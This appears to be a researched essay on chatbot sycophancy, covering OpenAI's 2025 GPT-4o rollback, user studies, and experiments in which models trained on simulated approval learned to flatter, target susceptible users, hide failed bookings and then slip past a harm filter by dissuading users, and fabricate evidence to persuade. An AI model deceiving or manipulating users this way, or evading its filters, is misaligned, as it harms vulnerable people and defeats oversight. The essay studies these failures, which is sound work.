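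Meta's later changes concern its assistant. In July 2026 Meta said it would alert parents if a teenager's chats suggested a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). In October it added parental supervision to the Meta AI app. Parents can see which topics their children ask about but cannot read the conversations (Hutchinson, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*, 2026).

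## ChatGPT in April 2025: the update that users preferred and OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI built ChatGPT as a general assistant, not a companion, and trains it to be correct and safe as well as likeable. But an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT's default model, GPT-4o, noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered and agreed with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Users in a live test had preferred the new version and come back to it more often. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the launch.

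OpenAI published two explanations. The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

### From candidate to rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. Engineers test many small changes to the training separately, then combine them into a single candidate. The training includes reinforcement learning with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April candidate combined fresher data, changes to memory and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

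According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers created many versions, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and gave those to some users in an A/B test. The winning version was known internally as HH. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what the company calls a "vibe check". A team member told the reporters that HH felt off. It did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

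The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says its testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy, although some said the model "felt" slightly off and some worried about its tone and style. That is hard to reconcile with a Slack channel about sycophancy, unless the discussion never reached the formal review. Both accounts agree that OpenAI chose to rely on good test results over its testers' impressions.

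The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI later said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, the company changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

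That version, called GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the worst version but left milder sycophancy in place for months.

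### How a new reward can weaken an old one

OpenAI believes that the changes in HH together weakened the influence of its main reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". This can happen even when nobody changes the main reward itself, as a small example shows.

Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan, and the model can write a candid reply or a flattering one. The primary reward gives the candid reply 8 points and the flattering one 6. A new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gives them 5 and 9, as does a second new reward, perhaps for replies that feel personal. Training uses a weighted average of the three rewards.

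| Weight on primary reward | Weight on thumbs | Weight on second new reward | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 80% | 20% | 0% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 80% | 0% | 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

The candid reply still scores higher when either new reward is added alone, so engineers who tested the two changes separately would see no reversal. When both are added, the flattering reply scores higher. The primary reward still rates the candid reply two points higher, but it now supplies only 60% of the score, and the flattering reply comes out ahead once that share drops below two-thirds.

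The model's behaviour can change much more sharply than the scores. If a policy starts out equally likely to write either reply and is trained with the divergence penalty from the first section at $\tau = 0.1$, it ends up about 3,000 times more likely to be candid than to flatter under the weights in the second or third row, but about 55 times more likely to flatter under those in the last row.

The weights can also be misleading, because a reward that barely distinguishes between two replies has little influence on their ranking, however large its weight. If the primary reward had scored the candid reply 7.1 and the flattering one 6.9, a weight of just 5% on thumbs would have been enough to reverse their order.

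These numbers are invented, because OpenAI has not published its own. OpenAI established that it had added the thumbs reward, that its offline tests and A/B tests had looked good, that no test in the launch process tracked sycophancy, and that it had launched despite its testers' doubts. But it called its explanation for the sycophancy an "early assessment". Each change "may have played a part", and user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

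Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a firmer account, in which OpenAI's teams reviewed what had gone into HH and traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement, similarly blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". This explanation is plausible, especially since Meta also found that thumbs-up data favoured flattery. Retraining HH without the thumbs reward would test it directly, by showing whether the flattery disappeared. None of the three accounts describes such a test, so it remains unclear whether the new reward would have caused the problem by itself.

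### What the A/B test measured

OpenAI's live tests record thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. HH's training had rewarded thumbs-ups, so its success on user approval partly reflected the same signal it had been trained on. Like the live tests of feeds, the A/B test could not detect whether users liked a model for a bad reason.

The result doesn't show that users preferred the flattery, though. HH also had changes to memory and fresher data, and either could have brought people back. No one knows whether the higher return rate would have lasted, because HH was fully in place for only about three days before the rollback began. The complaints came from people Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's "most vocal users", whose tastes may have differed from those of the people in the test. Users may also need time to notice sycophancy. One compliment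 from a chatbot can seem deserved, and they may not realise that everyone gets them until they have received several or seen a screenshot of someone else's.

By April 2025, the share of people returning to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure of success at OpenAI. The company had hired an audience-measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, said this was controversial among colleagues who cared more about whether a demonstration was impressive.

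OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, told the reporters that the company pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT "is useful enough to come back to". This is reasonable for much of what people do with ChatGPT, since someone whose code keeps failing will try another tool. It is less convincing for personal advice, where the user may never find out whether the advice was good. HH increased daily returns, but OpenAI judged its behaviour unacceptable within days, so at the least, tracking return visits did not reveal the problem.

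The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some users returned for many hours a day, which would count as success if measured by return visits. These cases can't show how many crises would have happened anyway, and not all of them were connected with HH, which was available only briefly.

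### Whether people prefer flattery

Experimenters can vary how much a chatbot agrees with the user while keeping the rest of it the same. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) gave 500 people short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots: one that affirmed the user's views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most want to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the affirming chatbot, compared with a third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

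An experiment by Hall and Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, compared these styles with an ordinary chatbot. Lee (2026) describes the design in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees with them"). Each of 438 participants discussed a relationship problem of their own with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with no special instructions. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one.

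Hall and Hart took the longer replies as a sign of deeper thinking, but people also write more when they are defending themselves. The experiment did not measure whether anyone made a better decision, and each person had only one conversation.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar pattern with less personal topics. They tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model: one with no special instructions, one instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees. In one study 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week, and in another 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. The sycophantic versions did no better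 than the ordinary one, but each study had only about 50 people per version and could have missed small differences.

In a much larger experiment, extra sycophancy made a chatbot less popular. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people each complete ten of 30 decision tasks, such as allocating an investment portfolio or forecasting the stock market. Participants rated a chatbot told to be more sycophantic as less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. There was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already offer close to the amount of validation users like best.

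If so, users' approval mainly discourages companies from making chatbots more candid, and gives them little reason to make an already agreeable chatbot more flattering. This also makes it less likely that flattery alone won the A/B test for HH. But the evidence isn't uniform, because people may want more validation when they discuss a failing relationship than when they choose investments, and people use ChatGPT for both.

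### What flattery does to judgement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reported that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when those actions involved deception or other harm. The paper also reported three experiments with 2,405 people in total. After a single interaction with a sycophantic AI about a personal conflict, participants were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they trusted the AI more.

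The comparison in the live experiment makes the size of this effect hard to interpret. In the 2025 preprint, 800 people each talked to one of two versions of GPT-4o. One had instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference between the groups therefore combines the effect of being flattered with the effect of being told off.

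Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one and found narrower effects. In a study of 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Effects did appear in a three-week study, in which 1,364 people either discussed personal topics every other day with one of three chatbots or had no chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, people given the sycophantic chatbot became more inclined to take personal problems to it, relative to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

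Participants did not spend less time with other people. The fall in satisfaction seemed to come from the comparison, because they felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. This small preference shift favours the product that caused it. It resembles the shift in the AI companionship experiments, but here the chatbot only had to agree with people, not seek a relationship with them.

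The effects on political subjects depend on how extreme the chatbot is. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments by Rathje and colleagues, who concluded that sycophantic chatbots risk making people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants tended to see these chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. In the third experiment, one-sided facts mainly drove the change in attitudes, while validation drove enjoyment. In principle, a chatbot could therefore be warm without slanting its facts. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models did not affect attitudes in this research, and that only models explicitly instructed to flatter or disagree sometimes did.

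Their own results are the best evidence that sycophancy doesn't always entrench people. Before each task, participants said which way they were leaning. The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. But people who started with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they used it than if they had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the chatbot would push them further apart. Using it also made people more accurate in tasks with a correct answer.

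This seems to be because even slanted advice contains information. Someone who has thought of three reasons to buy a share may hear them all repeated, along with one reason not to buy. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, users who expect some flattery discount it and still learn from the information. The version with extra sycophancy reduced disagreement less, but did not increase it. Participants who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than others did, which is consistent with learning to discount the flattery.

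Telling people about the flattery does not have the same effect. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Those who saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong trusted it less and were less inclined to return to it, but they were just as sure that they were in the right and no more willing to make amends. The Decoder reports that in the *Science* study, neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor knowing that the advice came from an AI protected people from its influence.

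These results need not contradict Conlon and Schwardmann's. In the label experiment, the chatbot was told to believe that the user was not in the wrong, so its advice contained few counterarguments for a sceptical user to find. Users can learn from a banner that advice is slanted and still not know what it left out.

### After the rollback

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour or personality problems block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction when using feedback. These commitments address the decision that went wrong in April. But OpenAI had trusted its old tests too, so how well the commitments work depends on whether the new tests measure the right thing.

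In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations after the release and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people.

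Many users disliked the change. They called the new model cold, and some said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had planned to shut down GPT-4o, but within days it agreed to keep the model available to paying customers. In October, Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again. OpenAI also gave users a choice of personalities.

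The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees with access to the message described it to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. One goal in a linked memo was to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

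A company can meet such a goal by making a more useful product, and the reported message contains no request for more flattery. But the message presents the less validating model as a commercial problem only two months after that model's release, and it sets a target for the kind of measure on which HH had done well.

OpenAI later let users adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company took account of people who preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth" when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI then scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026, saying only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune put this at about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. Thousands of messages about GPT-4o appeared during a live podcast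 with Altman, and some users began building copies of it.

The 0.1% probably understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. It is also hard to tell from the protests what people want. GPT-4o may have suited these users better than its successors did, or months of using it may have given them a taste for constant affirmation. As with clip B in the first section, their current preference is consistent with either explanation.

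Warmth may also be difficult to separate from sycophancy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) asked original models and versions trained to be warmer the same questions, with and without a false belief stated by the user, such as "I think the answer is X". Comparing the two sets of answers isolates the errors that come from going along with the user. Training for warmth can increase these errors, as the title indicates. OpenAI's warmth setting may work through instructions instead of further training, so its effect could differ.

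Recent models are still sycophantic by default. Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini on questions where a user had stated a view, and on factual questions where a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a different answer.

| Instructions to GPT-5.4-mini | Agrees with the user's stated view | Accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| None | 71.7% | 59.6% |
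| Put agreement before accuracy | 89.5% | 8.7% |

These scores may not carry over to OpenAI's larger models, and some agreement is justified because users are sometimes right. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, those models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

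Instructions can reduce the problem considerably, as the table shows. Lee describes another test, in which De la Rosa and Madisetti at Georgia Tech ran 1,280 simulated conversations between eight models and users with delusional beliefs. An instruction not to reinforce beliefs merely to please the user led to 73.8% fewer replies that affirmed the delusions. They did not test the instruction on real patients. In Naveed and Fain's study of real users, participants were least satisfied with the version of GPT-5.4-mini that gave the most accurate answers.

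## Language models trained on simulated users and audiences

Researchers have trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users, with language models playing the users. Outsiders cannot retrain ChatGPT to test whether the thumbs reward caused its flattery, and it would be unethical for a company to train a chatbot on the approval of people in crisis as an experiment. With simulated users, researchers can repeat the training, change who the users are and read every reply. As in simulations of recommenders, however, the researchers also decide what the users like, in this case by writing a prompt.

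### Training a chatbot on simulated ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reported such an experiment five months before the ChatGPT update. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been safety-trained, and put it in four settings.

| Setting | What the user brings | What raises the rating | What the chatbot learned to do |
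|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A temptation, such as gambling, drugs or theft | Encouragement | Endorse the temptation and leave out its consequences |
| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, which fails because of an error the user can't see | Hearing nothing about the error | Say the booking had worked, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking |
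| Advice | Doubts about trying something risky | Going ahead, which the simulation makes a good experience | Play down the risks so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | A question that gives away the user's views | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Each round of training had five steps:

1. The chatbot answers simulated users, whose situations come from a pool of about 130,000 that another language model wrote.
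2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10. The reward is $r = \sum_k k\,p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability that the model assigns to rating $k$. A user torn evenly between 6 and 9 therefore gives 7.5.
3. The researchers treat the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs, and discard the rest.
4. A method called KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) makes replies like those in the top group more likely and replies like those in the bottom group less likely. It needs only a good or bad label for each reply, which is what thumbs buttons supply.
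5. The updated chatbot starts again at step 1.

Before training, the chatbot behaved well in almost every case outside the advice setting. Within a few rounds it learned the behaviour in the table, which grew more extreme as training went on. One simulated user was a pharmacist with a gambling problem who was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called this "more like a temporary loan" and praised her for being proactive. Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, changed in the same direction.

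Polarising users raised the simulated recommenders' rewards only if they planned ahead. This chatbot did not need to plan ahead to cause harm, because its rewards covered only one or two turns of conversation. Training with up to ten steps was unstable and did not noticeably increase the harm. Williams and colleagues call the result "feedback gaming". It is closer to reward hacking than to preference shift, since the chatbot mostly exploits what its users already approve of.

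### How a chatbot finds the susceptible users

It isn't very surprising that a chatbot learns to give bad advice if all its users reward it. Many real people who discuss an addiction would rather hear hard truths, so the researchers also tested mixed populations in the therapy setting. Susceptible users rewarded encouragement, and the others rewarded sound advice. The chatbot could see notes about each user that hinted whether the person depended heavily on it or made their own decisions.

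Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while behaving properly with the other 98%. Treating the two groups differently earned more reward than treating everyone the same way could have.

The selection of training examples helps to explain how so few users could have such an effect. Suppose the researchers pool all users' conversations and select the top-rated sixteenth, or 6.25%, as thumbs-up examples. If the chatbot happens to encourage every susceptible user and gets top ratings for it, those conversations would be 2% of the total but 32% of the thumbs-up examples (2 ÷ 6.25). Encouraging anyone else would tend to earn a low rating and could end up among the thumbs-down examples. The chatbot would therefore be trained on examples of when to encourage people and when not to, and it could use the notes to distinguish the two cases.

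This behaviour is easy to miss. If 2% of users are susceptible and the chatbot encourages all of them and nobody else, 98% of its conversations are fine, and someone who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing no harmful ones. Average approval goes up, so an A/B test on ratings would favour the new version. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users also scored the same as the original model on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, probably because the benchmark questions don't include notes about a dependent user. Williams and colleagues compare the behaviour to a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular cue, except that nobody put it there deliberately.

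The notes arguably made it obvious whom to exploit, so the team ran follow-up tests in which half the users were susceptible. In one, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The chatbot learned to target the red group even faster than it had learned to target gullible users, perhaps because its safety training made it more careful with people described as gullible.

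In another test there were no notes and all users began in the same way, so the chatbot had to work out from the conversation who was susceptible. It acted harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with others. If only 2% of users were susceptible, this would be a poor strategy, because at the same rates about 93% of the harmful conversations would be with users who disliked them. Accurately targeting a very small group therefore seems to require a clear cue, but a chatbot that remembers past conversations may well have one.

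Some newer models exploit vulnerable customers without any such training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models a hidden business goal, such as getting an airline customer to accept a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. They compared customers who said money was extremely tight with customers who said it was not an issue, and distressed customers with calm ones. Twelve models used the customer's distress or money trouble as a reason to push the business's option. Across the nine open models, money trouble made this 10.4 percentage points more common than in the matched comparison, and distress made it 6.7 points more common. GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model, pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies.

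The study shows that most of these models can already do what training on approval might reward. Because they were following an instruction, it doesn't show that such training would lead them to target anyone.

Williams and colleagues asked one version of the chatbot to write out its reasons before replying. In that version's training, 10% of users were susceptible. It nearly always justified harmful advice by saying it was for the user's own good. In one case it also wrote that it needed to validate a drug user's beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". These explanations may not describe what produced the behaviour, because the chatbot had not written out its reasoning during training and the researchers had strongly prompted it to keep looking for deeper motives.

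### What the remedies changed

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into each round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They did improve the chatbot's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks, so a company that relied on those benchmarks would have concluded that the remedy worked.

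The team then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to remove harmful conversations before training. The team tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off, and a version that reused the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was consistently best.

In the booking setting, filtering changed the form of the deception. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users discover a false confirmation when they arrive at the airport, but those talked out of the trip may never discover the error. The filter had access to the failed booking result, and its instructions even gave hiding an error as an example of deception.

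Filtering failed for two reasons. In the booking and advice settings, GPT-4o-mini often didn't flag subtle steering as harmful. In the therapy and politics settings, it removed most of the bad conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the remaining borderline ones. A model trained only on filtered examples can therefore still produce replies that the filter would reject.

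The same kind of judge can still help check a finished model, at least where the harm is plain. But it needs conversations like those used in training, because other prompts may lack the cue that triggers the behaviour. Outside evaluators usually don't have access to the conversations that the company used to train the model.

### Competing for customers, voters and readers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write messages that win over an audience. The title refers to an essay by Scott Alexander about competition that pushes everyone to sacrifice something they value. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Their instructions were to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

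For each source, the model writes two messages, along with its reasoning for each. GPT-4o-mini then plays 20 people, who comment on both messages and choose one. Under rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the message that most of them chose. The loss is

$$L_{\text{RFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(m_y \mid a)\big]$$

where $a$ is the source, $m_y$ is the winning message with its reasoning, and $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to it. The losing message is discarded.

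The second method, called text feedback, adds the audience's comments:

$$L_{\text{TFB}} = L_{\text{RFT}} - \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)$$

Here $t_i$ is person $i$'s comment on the two messages. The model learns to imitate the winner and to predict what each person will think. Because a choice between two pitches doesn't reveal which part of the winning pitch worked, the comments can add useful detail, such as a mention of the price or the battery life.

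El and Zou used 1,024 sources per task for training and another 1,024 for testing. In the test, the audience chose between the outputs of the trained model and the untrained one. The table shows how often the audience chose the trained model's output, so 50% means no improvement.

| Task | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
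| Sales | 50.1% | 50.5% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | 52.4% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media | 55.4% | 57.5% | 52.8% | 52.4% |

They then asked a larger OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to check the messages for five kinds of misconduct:

| Misconduct | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
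| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

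El and Zou count each row as one case and report increases in nine out of ten. The exception is disinformation in Llama's posts, which decreased with both methods.

### What the percentages mean

The abstract reports a 7.5% "engagement boost" alongside 188.6% more disinformation. The engagement figure is Qwen's win rate of 57.5% minus 50%. Each simulated reader had to like exactly one of two posts, so the total number of likes could not change. The reported increases of 6.3% in sales and 4.9% in votes were also calculated by subtracting 50% from a win rate. If a rival used an equally good model, the advantage would disappear.

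The 188.6% is Qwen's relative increase from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. That is a real deterioration, but more than 95% of the posts still passed the check. Llama went from about 80 failing posts to 57 under text feedback, which was still more than Qwen had after training.

For sales and elections, the abstract combines figures from different models or methods. The 6.3% gain in sales came from Llama under rejection fine-tuning, where misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, but the abstract pairs it with a 14.0% rise that came from text feedback. For elections, it pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

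Most of the individual increases are small enough to be due to chance. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% under rejection fine-tuning, but only from about nine sales pitches to 15. If each message is treated as an independent draw, only the increase in disinformation in Qwen's posts is clearly larger than chance would explain. The consistent direction across nine rows is stronger evidence than most of the rows alone, although the two training methods are measured against the same untrained model in each comparison. El and Zou repeated GPT-4o's check three times, which measures the judge's consistency but not how much the results would vary if the models were retrained.

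The Qwen sales result also fits poorly with the idea of a bargain, since misconduct appeared to rise while sales barely improved. Llama's posts became more popular but contained disinformation less often. El and Zou report a strong correlation between performance and misconduct in eight of ten cases, but in each case they compared only the untrained model and two trained versions.

"Disinformation" here means numbers or quantitative claims that were not in the source, as identified by GPT-4o. In one example, an article put the death toll from a bombing at 78 or more, and the trained model's post gave it as 80. The check catches that error but would miss a false accusation with no numbers in it. The populism check looks for phrases such as "fight for the people", which many honest candidates use.

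### A different audience and a human check

The 20 simulated people were mostly an odd electorate. Their descriptions came from a dataset of film characters, and included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won about as often as before, or more often. Misconduct was less consistent. Averaged over both models and both training methods, the relative changes were:

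| Misconduct | Film characters | Demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populist language in elections | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation in elections | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | +22.1% | −5.7% |
| Disinformation on social media | +71.1% | +9.2% |

Misconduct fell in two of the 20 combinations of model, method and type of misconduct when the audience was simulated with film characters, and in seven when it was simulated with demographic profiles. Misrepresentation and populist language still increased with the demographic profiles, but unsafe encouragement did not. GPT-4o-mini played both audiences, so the comparison can't show how people would respond.

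El and Zou compared simulated preferences with those of real people for one model and one task. They showed 38 people pairs of sales texts for 49 products, one from the original Llama model and one from the version trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in the simulation. The paper's significance test treats the 925 choices as independent, although each person made many of them, so it understates the uncertainty.

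This is good evidence that a model can learn from simulated customers how to appeal to real ones. But the trained texts differed in many other ways, so it doesn't show that the misconduct was what appealed to them. Also, no one bought a product and then discovered that a claim about it was false. In one of the paper's examples, a trained model had made up the detail that a case was made of silicone.

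The experiment also leaves out much of normal competition. The two competing messages in training come from the same model, and the opponent in testing is a frozen copy of the model from before training. Because no rival adapts to what the trained model has learned, the paper's warning of a "race to the bottom" is an extrapolation. Models of competition are better suited to studying how rivals settle when all of them can adapt.

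In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), two agents running on larger models bid for a contract, and afterwards an agent could study what had happened and rewrite its own instructions. With no mention of deception in its instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5 went from winning 6% of bids to 48%, and the share of its turns containing deception rose from 64% to 78%. Five other models changed in the same direction. But each agent revised its strategy only once, and the researchers did not retrain any of the models. GPT-4o acted as both the client and the auditor that identified lies. The results show that large models can move towards deception after a single contest, but they do not establish the paper's claim that deception wins in the long run.

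### Training for persuasion

The closest follow-up to these experiments uses stronger training and a clearer test for lies. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to play a prosecutor in historical trials at London's Old Bailey. A larger Qwen model played a juror and stated how likely it was to convict. The reward was the change in that probability over three rounds of argument, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could count any claims the prosecutor made up.

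A sceptical juror began with a 10% chance of convicting. The smaller model's arguments raised that chance by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. Fabricated claims per trial rose from about one to more than six. The models also fabricated more when they later played a nutritionist or a seller arranging a house viewing, although they had not trained on those roles.

Logical argument, misrepresenting evidence and pressuring the juror were all among the tactics most strongly associated with a change of mind. The reward did not distinguish between honest and dishonest tactics, and training strengthened both.

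Some of the fabrication may have come from confusion about what was true. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether claims they had made up were true, versions from later in training made more mistakes. They also made more mistakes when asked during a trial than outside it. Teaching the models to recognise fabrications brought their accuracy close to perfect but hardly reduced their use of dishonest tactics.

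Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt reduced misconduct slightly at first, and showing the models honest examples before training reduced it more. Both effects faded as training for persuasion continued. A penalty built into the reward lasted longer:

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f - 0.3\,n$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\mu_3$ are the juror's probabilities of convicting before and after the argument, $r_f$ is the score for formatting, and $n$ is the number of types of misconduct that a judge finds. Each type lowers the reward by 0.3, so it raises the total only if it increases the probability of conviction by more than 30 percentage points. With this penalty, misconduct fell by more than half in both models. Their persuasiveness improved by about a quarter, far less than under the original reward. Combining the penalty with honest examples from GPT-5.4-mini gave a better balance between persuasiveness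 and avoiding misconduct.

The penalty worked better on pressure than on distortion, which is harder to spot than pressure. The same Qwen model also acted as the juror, as the judge whose findings set the penalty, and as the auditor that measured the result. A prosecutor that learned to hide fabrications from this judge would still score as honest on the paper's main measure. Williams and colleagues' booking chatbot learned to exploit that kind of gap in its filter, so a separate auditor would have made the result more convincing.

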